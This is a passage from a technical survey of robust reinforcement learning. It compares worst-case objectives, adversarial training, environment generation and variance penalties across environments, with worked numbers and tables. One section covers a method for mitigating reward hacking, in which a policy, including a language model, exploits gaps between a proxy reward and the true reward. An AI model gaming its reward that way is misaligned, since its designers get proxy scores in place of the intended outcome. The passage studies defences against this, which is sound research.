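| Careful | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 4 + 4 = 8 |

If the friction stays fixed, the fast policy scores 4 points higher than the careful one in every environment. Training against the adversary that changes the friction would still select the careful policy, to protect against changes that never happen.

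The same thing can happen inside a critic. M3DDPG, a 2019 method designed for multiplayer games, trains its critic towards r + γ min Q(s′,π(s′),ω′), with the minimum over ω′. This assumes the environment may switch to its worst setting at each step. Tanabe and colleagues consider M3DDPG too cautious for environments that stay fixed. In most of their tests, it had a lower worst-case return than a version of M2TD3 built on the same underlying algorithm. The stronger adversary would be appropriate for a drone in gusty wind, where conditions change within an episode.

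An adversary that acts at every step can also spoil the training itself. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, examined a simulated walker during RARL training. It was often close to the floor and barely moving, in states that taught it little about running. Earlier researchers had dealt with this by raising the adversary's strength gradually. Wu and colleagues instead change the adversary's reward from −r to

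−(r + R(s))

where R(s) grows as the robot gets into danger, for instance as its torso drops below a threshold. The adversary now loses reward when the robot is about to fall, so it learns to ease off there and pushes hard only when the robot is stable. Over five training runs, this gave higher and steadier returns than an adversary that ignored the danger. An adversary that pushed harder in dangerous states made training much less stable.

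The method, called RACER, also penalises the squared difference between the predictions of two critics. Its underlying algorithm trains both critics and uses the lower prediction to guard against overestimates, but under attack the two can disagree widely, which makes the lower one far too pessimistic. Both changes address problems in training, but the adversary does more than minimise the protagonist's return. The game is therefore no longer zero-sum, and RACER does not strictly optimise the worst case.

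### Generating new environments

M2TD3 needs a simulator with a few adjustable numbers. The shape of a mug or the scenery behind a robot can't be reduced to a short list of parameters by hand. DRAGEN, which Ren and Majumdar (2021) present in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, learns such a list from examples. Starting from a set of training environments, it repeats four steps:

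1. Train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress each environment into a short code and rebuild it from the code. Train a third network to predict, from the code, how badly the current policy does.
2. Take the codes of some existing environments and move them by gradient ascent on the predicted cost, minus a penalty for moving far from the start.
3. Stop when the predicted cost has risen by a fifth of its range over the training set, and decode the result into a new environment.
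4. Add the new environments to the training set and improve the policy on all of them.

The program needs the predictor because it cannot differentiate through the simulator. Ren and Majumdar also limit how steeply the prediction can change with the code. Two environments then get very different predicted costs only if their codes are far apart, so the distance between codes measures differences that matter for the task. The uncertainty set contains every distribution of codes within a certain average distance of the training set, but the program replaces this hard limit with the penalty in step 2.

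In one test, a policy had to swing a pendulum upright using camera images of a coloured ellipse on a plain background. When the ellipse was closer to the centre than in training, DRAGEN scored 0.43, compared with 0.36 for training without new images, on a scale where 1 matches a policy given the pendulum's true state. On the training images, DRAGEN scored slightly lower than training without new images, 0.86 compared with 0.89. In a related test with handwritten digits as the background, Ren and Majumdar removed the cost predictor and moved the codes at random. The score on the digit 6 fell from 0.84 to 0.76, so searching for difficult environments helped more than random variation alone.

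DRAGEN was also tested on grasping with a real robot arm and 40 household objects. Three policies trained with DRAGEN picked up 39, 39 and 38 of them. Three trained with domain randomisation, which built random objects out of simple shapes, picked up 36 each, and policies trained on the original objects alone picked up 33 or 34. DRAGEN took six hours to train, compared with eight for domain randomisation and four for the original objects. All these scores are averages over new environments, so they show that adversarial environments help a policy generalise, but not how well it performs in the worst case.

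### When the adversary chooses the reward

An adversary can also change the reward instead of the physics. Designers often train on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, and a policy may exploit the differences between the two. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) treat every plausible true reward as a separate environment and maximise the return under the worst one.

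The uncertainty set depends on a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It contains every reward function that has a correlation of exactly r with the proxy over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Liu and colleagues rescale rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. The adversary's best choice then has an exact formula, and the worst-case return of a policy π is

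r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − P²)

P is the policy's average proxy reward, and χ² measures how much its state and action visits differ from the reference policy's. The first term is the part of the proxy reward that the correlation guarantees. The second term covers the worst case, in which the rest of the true reward penalises the policy's new behaviour.

With a correlation of r = 0.4, a policy with P = 2 and χ² = 4.25 has a worst-case return of 0.8 − 0.46 = 0.34. A policy that earns more from the proxy (P = 3) but departs much further from the reference policy (χ² = 25) has a worst-case return of 1.2 − 3.67 = −2.47. The formula also removes the need to train an adversary, and so avoids the risk that adversarial training diverges. It fails for behaviour that the reference policy never shows, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad the true reward could be there.

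Liu and colleagues compared this with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty based on χ². The five settings were cars merging in traffic, lockdown rules in a pandemic, insulin doses, a grid world with tomato plants to water, and a language model. For the language model, the proxy was a 70-million-parameter reward model and the true reward was an 8-billion-parameter one. The worst-case columns use the rescaled rewards and leave out behaviour the reference policy never showed. The true rewards are in each setting's own units.

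| Setting | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max-min | True reward, reference policy | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −19,600 | −268 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
| Pandemic | −5,310,000 | −63 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Insulin | −27.5 | −1.7 | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 |
| Tomatoes | −1.51 | −1.37 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language model | −1.84 | −0.10 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

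The max-min policies have a better worst case than ORPO's in every setting, sometimes by a huge factor. Their true reward is lower than ORPO's in three settings and higher in two. In the pandemic setting, ORPO's policy earned less true reward than the reference policy, a failure that both methods are meant to prevent and that the max-min policy avoided.

But every worst-case figure in the table is negative. A policy that copied the reference would have P = 0 and χ² = 0, so it would score 0. All the max-min policies are therefore worse than the reference on the objective they were trained to maximise. The training evidently stops well short of the optimum, and the formula's guarantee does not rule out harm in any of the five settings.

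Worst-case results are better with a smaller uncertainty set. In a second version, the true reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars, and the adversary chooses only the weights. Within that set, policies trained this way had worst-case values of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic, both better than the reference policy. When the test included features of the true reward that the proxy lacked, the values fell to −0.12 and −0.17.

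Liu and colleagues also measured average returns across reward functions, drawing 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlation levels in the traffic and pandemic settings. Over a wide range of levels, the max-min policies had a higher mean return and a lower variance between reward functions than ORPO's policies.

The results depend heavily on r, which the designer has to guess. In the tomato setting, training with r = 0.4 gave a true reward of 8.24, while r = 0.1 and r = 0.7 gave 0.13 and 0.16, far below the reference policy's 5.96. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value. They chose r for each setting by the worst-case score, since a designer would not know the true reward.

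## How is a variance penalty across environments optimised?

A variance penalty, like the exponential weights, gives more weight to environments with low returns. Its weights follow directly from the objective, but unlike exponential weights they can be negative. Training then pushes returns down in the environments with negative weights.

### The gradient and its negative weights

Write m for the mean of J(π,e) over the environment distribution. The variance equals Eₑ[J²] − m², and differentiating m − β Varₑ[J] with respect to the policy's parameters gives

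∇(m − β Varₑ[J]) = Eₑ[ (1 − 2β(J(π,e) − m)) · ∇J(π,e) ]

This is the gradient of ordinary domain randomisation, except that each environment has a weight of 1 − 2β(J(π,e) − m). The weights average 1, and environments with returns below the mean m get weights above 1.

Policy P has returns of 100 in environments A, B and C and 20 in D, so its mean return is 80. At β = 0.01, the weight is 0.6 on A, B and C and 2.2 on D. At β = 0.03, the weight is −0.2 on A, B and C and 4.6 on D, so a gradient step pushes the returns in A, B and C down. An environment's weight turns negative when its return exceeds the mean by more than 1/(2β). For P, this happens in A, B and C when β exceeds 0.025.

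Lowering the high returns reduces the variance, so the gradient is correct. The problem is the objective, which ranks Q above P once β exceeds about 0.0043 and R above Q once β exceeds about 0.67. But R earns between 15 and 30 points less than Q in every environment, so someone who cares only about these four environments has no reason to choose it.

Training can go wrong well before β reaches 0.67. For policy Q, the weights on A and B turn negative at β = 0.1. Above that value, the gradient favours lowering reward in A and B if the policy can do so without affecting C and D. A designer can prevent this by setting negative weights to zero, but the update then no longer follows the gradient of the stated objective.

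### Separating luck from real differences

The program has to estimate J(π,e) from rollouts. Suppose it draws N environments at random, runs L rollouts in each and averages the returns. Luck shifts each average up or down, which makes the environments look more different than they are. The expected value of the measured variance is

Varₑ[J] + Eₑ[σ²(e)]/L

where σ²(e) is the variance of the return within environment e.

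With one rollout per environment, the measured variance is about 1600 for both P (1200 + 400) and the imagined second policy that fails one episode in five in every environment (0 + 1600), so both receive about the same penalty. With ten rollouts per environment, the measured variance is about 1240 for P and 160 for the second policy.

The bias is easy to remove if there are at least two rollouts per environment. Let s²(e) be the sample variance of the L returns in e, with divisor L − 1. Then

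corrected variance = (variance of the N averages, with divisor N − 1) − (mean of s²(e))/L

has an expected value of exactly Varₑ[J]. If the N environments are the complete list and equally likely, the result needs multiplying by (N − 1)/N. The corrected figure is sometimes negative, especially for a policy like the second one, and rounding it up to zero would bring back an upward bias.

Two rollouts per environment are often enough. If returns were normally distributed with P's variances, 240 rollouts would give a standard error of about 183 with two in each of 120 environments, and about 366 with ten in each of 24. Visiting more environments helps more than measuring each one accurately, as long as returns vary less between rollouts in the same environment than between environments.

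Correcting the variance does not correct the gradient, which multiplies a weight by ∇J. If both are estimated from the same rollout, their errors are correlated. Take P in D at β = 0.01, where the correct weight is 2.2. A single failed rollout gives a weight of 2.6 and a single success gives 0.6, which average 2.2 over many rollouts. But the simplest policy gradient multiplies each rollout's term by its return, so the failures, with a return of 0, contribute nothing. The successes get a weight of 0.6, the same as a success in A, so the extra emphasis on D is lost.

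Two independent rollouts per environment also solve this. The program calculates the weight from one rollout and the gradient from the other, then swaps the rollouts' roles. It estimates m from the other environments in the batch. The update is then correct on average.

### V-REx and MM-REx

The best-known penalty on variance between environments comes from supervised learning, in which a model learns to predict labels. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) uses the term "risk" for R(e), the model's expected loss in environment e. Its method, V-REx, minimises

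Σₑ R(e) + β Var[R(e)]

If the loss is the negative of the return, this is the objective above with a sum in place of the mean, so with N environments β must be N times as large to have the same effect.

The paper derives this penalty from a worst-case objective, MM-REx. An adversary chooses a weight for each environment, and the weights must sum to 1 but may each be as low as λ. With returns instead of losses, the objective becomes

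maximise (1 − Nλ) · minₑ J(π,e) + λ · Σₑ J(π,e)

Setting λ = 0 gives the ordinary worst-case objective. A negative λ puts a negative weight on every environment except the worst. For policy P at λ = −1, for example, the weights are 4 on D and −1 on each of A, B and C. R scores higher than Q when λ is below −0.375, so MM-REx can also select a policy that is worse in every environment. MM-REx lowers the better returns at any negative λ, whereas the variance penalty lowers only those far above the mean.

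The paper recommends the variance form, V-REx, over MM-REx because it is simpler, more stable and more effective. The MM-REx gradient jumps whenever a different environment becomes the worst, while the V-REx gradient changes smoothly as the risks approach each other. The main comparison uses Colored MNIST, where a model must distinguish handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. Shape predicts the label 75 per cent of the time. Colour predicts it 80 per cent of the time in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other, but only 10 per cent in the test environment.

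| Objective | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Worst training environment | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |

This is also the best argument for negative weights. A model that relies on shape is less accurate in both training environments than one that relies on colour, so in training it resembles policy R. Optimising the worst case therefore produces a model that relies on colour, which fails in the test. Optimising with the variance penalty avoids this because colour's usefulness differs between the training environments. So the objection to R is decisive if the policy will only be used in A to D, but weaker if these are a sample from a wider range of environments in which the same differences could be larger.

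The argument's assumption that unequal performance is a sign of a bad model does not hold when one environment is simply harder. If no policy could earn more than 20 in D, a program could reduce the variance only by lowering the returns elsewhere. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* tested a similar case with linear models by varying the label noise between environments. In one version, the squared error in the coefficients of the misleading features was about 19 with the penalty, compared with 0.1 for invariant risk minimisation, a method that looks for features whose best predictor is the same in every environment. The experimenters also tried to correct for the different noise levels by subtracting each environment's total label variance from its loss, but this did not solve the problem.

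The good result on Colored MNIST also depends on how researchers choose the settings, and some published scores on that task used settings tuned on the test set. The same paper reports results for V-REx on DomainBed, a benchmark suite, with settings chosen using only the training environments. On that suite's version of Colored MNIST, V-REx scored 52.1 per cent and plain averaging scored 52.0. On three sets of ordinary images, the two methods differed by less than one point, and neither was consistently ahead. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, found that V-REx and similar methods handle wrong labels better than averaging in synthetic tests, but saw no clear evidence that they beat it on real-world data. The evidence for the penalty therefore comes mostly from tasks built to contain a misleading feature.

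The timing of the penalty also matters. On Colored MNIST, a strong penalty at the start pushes the model towards giving the same output for every input, because that makes the risks equal. If the penalty arrives too late, the network has already memorised the training examples and all the losses are close to zero. In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of the first problem is a policy that falls over immediately in every environment, which has zero variance. It therefore makes sense to start with β near zero and raise it later, much as EPOpt starts with ε = 1.

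### Equal losses are not equal returns

In its reinforcement-learning experiments, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* penalises the variance of a reward-prediction loss across the training environments, not the variance of returns. The loss is that of a separate network, which learns to predict the next three rewards. The experiments use two simulated tasks: walking, and using a finger to spin an object. In both, the policy observes a noisy version of the state together with clean copies of one or two state variables. The simulator multiplies these copies by 1 in one training environment, by 2 in the other, and by 3 in the test environment.

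The experimenters used a third task to choose the penalty weight (1) and when to raise it (after 10,000 iterations). Over ten runs, V-REx did better than averaging and invariant risk minimisation on the other two tasks. The paper gives these results as learning curves, without final returns, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

Environments can have equal losses even when their returns are very different. A network that correctly predicts returns of 100 in A and 20 in D has zero loss in both, so the penalty is zero, but the variance of P's return is still 1200.

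Two later methods apply V-REx to other losses. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) trains a robot arm in simulators with random colours and textures, and penalises the variance of the errors in predicting rewards and next states. *VIBR* (Dupuis, Rabarisoa and colleagues, 2023) shows a critic several views of the same state. It compares the critic's prediction from one view with the training target calculated from another, and penalises the variance of the error over all pairs of views.

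In both cases the environments differ only in appearance, so a policy that ignored appearance would earn the same return in all of them, and equal losses are a sensible goal. Equal losses are much less useful when the environments differ in mass or friction, because the policy can fail in one environment even if every prediction is accurate.

### Penalties on variance within one environment

The standard way of estimating the variance of the return fails when the environment changes between episodes. This makes it harder to reuse the many methods that penalise variance within a single environment. Switching environments between episodes might otherwise extend these methods, because the total variance of the return would then include the differences between environments.

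*Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) measures the variance of the return that follows a given state and action in one environment. Alongside the usual critic Q, it trains a second critic for the variance, using

σ(s,a) = E[ δ² + γ²σ(s′,a′) ], with δ = r + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Here δ is the error in the critic's prediction at one step. Summing the squared errors gives the right variance only if errors at different steps are uncorrelated, and a hidden environment that lasts for a whole episode makes them correlated. Suppose one environment gives a reward of 1 at each of 100 steps, another gives −1, and both are equally likely. A critic whose only input is the time step predicts 0 at every step, so with γ = 1 the formula gives a variance of 100. But the return is either 100 or −100, so its variance is 10,000.

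Within one environment, the method reduces variance but also lowers the mean somewhat. The table compares it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, on three simulated robots.

| Robot | Mean return, PPO | Mean return, variance penalty | Reduction in variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,557 | 1,373 | 93% |
| Hopper | 1,944 | 1,624 | 39% |
| Walker2d | 3,058 | 2,625 | 24% |

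*Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic*, from September 2026, aims to penalise the same variance without the second critic. One version tracks how far each value estimate has moved around its running average during training. The other keeps ten copies of the value table, trains each on a random half of the steps, and measures how much their estimates differ. Both versions measure variation in the estimates of the expected return rather than the spread of the returns themselves. Noisy rewards increase both kinds of variation, but with a shrinking learning rate, the differences between the copies fade even if the returns stay just as variable.

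The convergence proof requires only that the estimate stay within fixed bounds. Even a constant would meet this requirement, so the proof guarantees that training converges but not that returns become less variable. The evidence for less variable returns comes from experiments, including a simulation fitted to data from a factory that makes superconducting wire. With the running-average version at β = 0.01, the standard deviation of the return fell from 6.78 to 2.52 and the mean fell from 58.8 to 56.6. Raising β to 1 increased the standard deviation to 4.16. With the ten-copy version at β = 0.01, the standard deviation was 5.55, compared with 4.48 without a penalty.

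Penalising variation in return within one environment can also make a policy more robust in others. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Risk-averse formulation*, Clavier, Allassonnière and Le Pennec (2022) penalise the standard deviation of the return under the training dynamics, aiming to make the policy robust to changes in those dynamics. They calculate the standard deviation from quantiles of the return predicted by their critic. They trained three simulated robots, each at a single mass, and tested them at between half and twice that mass. With a suitable penalty, performance on all three was more robust to these changes than with soft actor-critic, a standard method.

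The best penalty weight was 5 for the hopping robot and about 2 for the walker. Too strong a penalty lowered the running robot's average return. This approach works only if returns already vary at the training mass, so training in A alone would not reveal the risk of a policy like P.

Xia and Yu (2025), in *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, measure the variance of the total reward over a fixed number of steps, in one known environment and from a given starting state. Dynamic programming cannot handle this variance directly, because it does not split into a separate term for each step. They use the fact that the variance of G is the smallest value of E[(G − y)²] over all numbers y, reached when y is the mean. With y fixed, the problem becomes

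maximise E[ G − β(G − y)² ]

Dynamic programming can solve this if the state also records the reward earned so far, because the best action can depend on it. After unusually high early rewards, a policy may even avoid further reward, because the expression falls once G exceeds y + 1/(2β). Their algorithm sets y to the mean return of the current policy, solves for a new policy, and repeats. It reaches a local optimum, which was also the global optimum in their portfolio and queueing examples but not always in inventory management.

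The same identity works between environments, with J(π,e) in place of G:

maximise over π and y: Eₑ[ J(π,e) − β(J(π,e) − y)² ]

With y fixed, each environment contributes a separate term to the objective, so a program can process environments one at a time and update y as a running mean. Each term peaks at J = y + 1/(2β). For policy P at β = 0.03, the peak is at about 97. The return in A is 100, which is past the peak, so A's weight is negative. Xia and Yu's dynamic programming does not apply here, because although a policy can track the reward it has earned in the current episode, J(π,e) is an average over many episodes and has to be estimated from separate rollouts.

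## When are a worst-case objective and a variance penalty the same?

If an adversary can change the probabilities of the environments only within tight limits, the worst case over those changes exactly equals the average with a penalty on variation between environments. The two differ once the adversary would need negative probabilities, which the penalty formula allows but a probability distribution cannot contain.

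### Reweighting with a budget

Let p(e) be the probability of environment e in the environment distribution. The adversary replaces p with other probabilities q to make the mean return as low as possible, subject to a budget ρ:

Σₑ p(e) · (q(e)/p(e) − 1)² ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0, the objective is the plain average. With four equally likely environments, moving all the probability to one of them makes the sum 3, so a budget of 3 or more gives the ordinary worst case.

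Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, solve this problem for the losses of individual training examples, and the same steps work for the returns of environments. Write m for the mean of J(π,e) and σ for its standard deviation between environments. Since p and q both sum to one,

Σ q·J = m + Σ p · (q/p − 1) · (J − m)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum cannot fall below −√ρ · σ. It reaches that value when

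q/p = 1 − √ρ · (J − m)/σ

so the worst reweighted mean is m − √ρ · σ. This requires every q to be non-negative, which holds as long as √ρ is at most σ divided by the gap between the highest return and the mean.

For policy P, with returns of 100, 100, 100 and 20, the standard deviation is 34.6. A budget of ρ = 0.25 raises the probability of D from 0.25 to 0.47 and gives a worst reweighted mean of 62.7. At ρ = 3, all the weight is on D and the formula gives 20, which is P's lowest return. For Q, with returns of 80, 80, 75 and 65, the weights on A and B reach zero when √ρ is about 1.22, and the formula no longer holds for larger values.

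| Budget ρ | P, formula | P, true worst case | Q, formula | Q, true worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 62.7 | 62.7 | 71.9 | 71.9 |
| 1.5 | 37.6 | 37.6 | 67.5 | 67.5 |
| 3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 64.4 | 65.0 |
| 20 | −74.9 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 65.0 |

At ρ = 3 the formula already gives Q a value of 64.4, which is lower than its return in any environment, so no average of those returns could produce it. The formula can only err by being too low, because requiring non-negative weights leaves the adversary fewer choices.

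The difference matters when a designer compares Q with R. Q earns more than R in every environment, so its mean is higher under any non-negative weights, and the true worst-case value never ranks R above Q. A standard-deviation penalty does so once its coefficient passes about 4.1. At that point the formula puts a weight of −0.58 on each of A and B and 1.92 on D. (MM-REx allows negative weights like these on purpose.)

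Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, apply the same argument to whole environments in supervised learning. They propose penalising the standard deviation of the risks instead of the variance, and call the result equivalent to MM-REx. That claim is too strong, because the matching coefficient in their proof changes from model to model. For example, the coefficient that reproduces the plain worst case is 1.73 for P and 1.63 for Q. A designer who fixes one coefficient for all policies is therefore optimising a different objective.

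### From the standard deviation to the variance

A penalty on the variance itself appears when the adversary pays for changing the probabilities instead of having a fixed budget. It chooses q to minimise

Σ q·J + (1/4β) · Σ p · (q/p − 1)²

The adversary's best choice is q/p = 1 − 2β(J − m), which gives a minimum of m − β Var[J]. The gradient of the variance-penalised objective uses the same weights, so each gradient step trains against this adversary as long as the weights stay non-negative. For P at β = 0.01, the reweighted mean is 56 and the penalty for moving q away from p is 12. Their sum is 68, which equals 80 − 0.01 × 1200.

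A given β implies a budget of 4β² Var[J], which depends on the policy. At β = 0.01, the budget is 0.48 for P and 0.015 for Q. A variance penalty therefore gives the adversary a larger budget against policies whose returns vary more, whereas a standard-deviation penalty fixes the budget in advance.

In the form that Xia and Yu use, each environment contributes J − β(J − y)², which starts to fall once J exceeds y + 1/(2β). Holding the term at its peak value from there on removes the negative weights. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Criteria*, give this flattened function for β = 1/2 and note that it equals the mean minus half the variance if the outcome never exceeds its mean by more than 1. In general, the flattened version is the charged worst case with non-negative weights. At β = 1, Q scores 37.5 under the plain variance penalty, below R's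 50, but 65.75 under the flattened version.

*Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016) makes a similar case for the worst-case form, which penalises only the downside. It adds that the plain variance penalty is generally not convex, so an optimiser can get stuck in a poor local solution, whereas the worst-case form is convex whenever the underlying loss is. Convexity matters little for neural-network policies, because their training problems are not convex under either objective. The worst-case form still protects against ranking R above Q when training these policies.

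Other ways of measuring the distance between p and q lead to almost the same penalty when the adversary is weak, because a smooth divergence has its minimum at q/p = 1 and looks like a parabola near it. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) states the resulting link to variance for a bound on the divergence, and *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) derives it for a penalty on the divergence. *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017) notes that worst-case objectives also depend on other features of the distribution, but that these matter less than the mean and variance when the robustness parameter is small. The choice of divergence starts to matter when the adversary is strong.

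### Exponential utility

Relative entropy is another common measure of distance, Σ q log(q/p). If the adversary pays 1/η for each unit of it, the worst case has a closed form:

min over q of { Σ q·J + (1/η) Σ q log(q/p) } = −(1/η) log Σ p · exp(−ηJ)

The right-hand side is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, meaning the sure return that a decision-maker with that utility would value as highly as the uncertain one. A larger η means more aversion to risk. Howard and Matheson studied this objective for Markov decision processes in 1972. For small η, as Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz show, it is approximately

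m − (η/2) · Var[J]

so η plays the part of 2β. The adversary's best q is the set of exponential weights from group reweighting. They are always positive, so exponential utility never ranks R above Q.

The table compares the two objectives for policy P.

| η | Exponential utility | Mean − (η/2) × variance | Weight on D under exponential utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 78.8 | 78.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 65.6 | 68.0 | 0.62 |
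| 0.1 | 33.9 | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 26.9 | −40.0 | 1.00 |

At η = 0.02, exponential utility gives P a lower score than the variance formula does, because it also depends on skew, and P's one bad return is far below the rest. As η increases, the exponential utility score levels off towards 20, while the variance formula's score keeps falling.

The same identity holds inside a single environment, with the return G of an episode in place of J(π,e), but the adversary is different. Osogami proves in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* that maximising exponential utility is equivalent to a worst case in which the adversary alters the transition probabilities in every state, subject to a relative-entropy penalty at every step. This adversary can only reweight transitions that are already possible. In a deterministic simulator with a fixed start and a deterministic policy,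 there is nothing to reweight, so the exponential utility of G gives no protection against a wrong friction value. Applying the utility to J(π,e) across a range of friction values does protect against this error.

*A Policy Gradient Algorithm for the Risk-Sensitive Exponential Cost MDP* (2022) connects this penalty on relative entropy to a hard bound on it, for long-run average cost. As with β and ρ, the bound that matches a given penalty depends on the policy. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023) extends the equivalence from relative entropy to convex risk measures in general, and recommends the penalty form when the uncertainty set cannot be written down explicitly.

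### The tail average as a cap

The tail average fits into the same picture with a cap on each environment instead of a total budget:

q(e)/p(e) ≤ 1/ε for every e

The adversary raises the probability of the worst environments to the cap, takes the probability from the best ones, and stops when q sums to one. At ε = 1/2 the probability of D can at most double, to 0.5, so P scores 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60, as before. At ε = 1/4 or below, the adversary can put all the probability on D.

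Any q that respects the cap has a squared divergence of at most (1 − ε)/ε. It follows that

tail average ≥ m − √((1 − ε)/ε) · σ

For the worst tenth of environments, the coefficient is 3, so their mean is at most three standard deviations below the overall mean. A designer who knows only the mean and the variance can use this as a guaranteed lower bound, though it is often loose. For P at ε = 1/2, the bound is 45.4, while the actual tail average is 60.

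The tail average does not become a variance penalty when the adversary is weak, because it constrains the adversary with a cap rather than a smooth divergence. Lowering ε slightly below 1 removes a small fraction of the best environments, so the score falls in proportion to the gap between the best returns and the mean. At ε = 0.95, P scores 78.9 and Q scores 74.7. Their variances differ by a factor of 32, but the drops from their means differ only by a factor of 4.

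Over an episode of many steps, it also matters whether the cap applies to each transition or to the whole path. Osogami's equivalence for the tail average caps each transition separately, which matches a risk measure computed step by step. With a cap of 2 per step, the adversary can make a particular ten-step path up to 1,024 times as likely, whereas the tail average of the total return at ε = 1/2 allows only a factor of 2 for the whole path. *On the Foundation of Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) credits Chow and colleagues with the corresponding result for the total return, in which the adversary multiplies transition probabilities.

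### Replacing the adversary with a regulariser

In some cases a program can work out the adversary's best move by formula and subtract the damage from the reward. The subtracted term is a regulariser, and training then needs no inner minimisation. Derman, Men and colleagues (2023), in *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, do this for uncertain rewards and transitions together. Their uncertainty set has four defining features:

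- It surrounds a known nominal model.
- In each state, the errors in the rewards of the different actions form a vector of length at most α_r.
- In each state, the errors in the transition probabilities, taken over all actions and next states, form a vector of length at most α_P.
- The adversary chooses the errors in each state independently of those in other states.

The worst-case value of a policy is then its value in the nominal model with this penalty in each state s:

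‖π(s)‖ · (α_r + γ · α_P · ‖v‖)

Here v lists the worst-case values of all the states, and ‖π(s)‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities in s. A policy that always takes the same action has ‖π(s)‖ = 1, while one that chooses evenly among four actions has ‖π(s)‖ = 1/2. Mixing actions reduces the damage because the adversary must divide its error among them. "Twice regularised" refers to the dependence on both the policy and the values.

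On a five-by-five grid, the regulariser and the inner minimisation gave the same values, but evaluating a policy took 0.02 seconds with the regulariser and 54.8 seconds with the inner minimisation. A neural network trained with the regulariser at a single setting on three classic control tasks was about as robust to changed physics as one trained with the inner minimisation, and each learning step was about nine times faster.

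The convergence proof requires a very small transition radius α_P, below about 0.001 with γ = 0.99 and 100 states. A second condition, which Derman and colleagues say is hard to interpret, limits α_P to the smallest transition probability in the state. A single impossible transition therefore forces α_P to zero, and most transitions in a grid world are impossible. So the proof doesn't seem to cover the paper's grid experiments, although the method worked there.

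Kumar, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, object that the set includes transition rules whose probabilities do not sum to one. Suppose that 25 states all have a value of 100. Where the robot goes next then makes no difference, yet ‖v‖ is 500 and the penalty is large. Kumar and colleagues require the errors to sum to zero for each action, which replaces ‖v‖ with

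√( Σₛ (v(s) − average of v)² )

This quantity is the standard deviation of the values across states, multiplied by the square root of the number of states, and it is zero in the example. It comes from the same argument as the standard-deviation penalty between environments. The radius must again be small enough to keep all probabilities non-negative. Kumar and colleagues also extend the method to forbid transitions that are impossible in the nominal model.

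Neither set describes a robot whose friction is unknown but the same everywhere. As with the delivery robot, an adversary that chooses separately in each state makes the policy guard against changes that never happen. The regulariser still gives a lower bound if the set contains all the real environments, but the bound may be very pessimistic.

### Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Many standard algorithms, including soft actor-critic, maximise expected reward plus the entropy of the policy's actions. The entropy term rewards the policy for keeping its choices random. Researchers had long noticed that such policies cope well with disturbances, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

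For rewards, they show that the objective is equivalent to a worst case over a particular set. Take their example of a single choice between two actions that pay 2 and 1, and let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which the adversary cuts the two rewards. The set is

log(exp(d₁) + exp(d₂)) ≤ ε

With ε = log 2, the original rewards lie on the edge of the set, so the adversary can lower one reward only by raising the other. A policy that always takes the first action can lose up to 0.69, so its worst-case reward is 1.31. The maximum-entropy policy takes the first action 73 per cent of the time, and its worst case is 1.62, which occurs when the adversary sets both rewards to that value. A larger ε lowers every policy's worst case by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change.

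This is a narrow kind of robustness. Derman and colleagues derive a set of reward functions for the same entropy term in which each action's reward is at least log(1/π(a)) above its nominal value, where π(a) is the action's probability. So no reward function in the set gives any action less than its nominal reward.

For dynamics the result is a lower bound, not an equivalence. Let p be the training dynamics and p̃ the adversary's. At each step along the policy's path, take the ratio p/p̃, sum it over all actions and next states, and take the logarithm. The set contains every p̃ for which the expected total of these logarithms is at most ε. The total is large when p̃ makes a common transition rare. To get a guarantee for a positive reward r over episodes of T steps, a designer has to train on a more pessimistic reward:

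(1/T) · log r + entropy of the next state

Training on r itself gives no such guarantee for r. The entropy of the next state is also hard to estimate unless the randomness is the same everywhere, in which case the designer can drop the entropy term.

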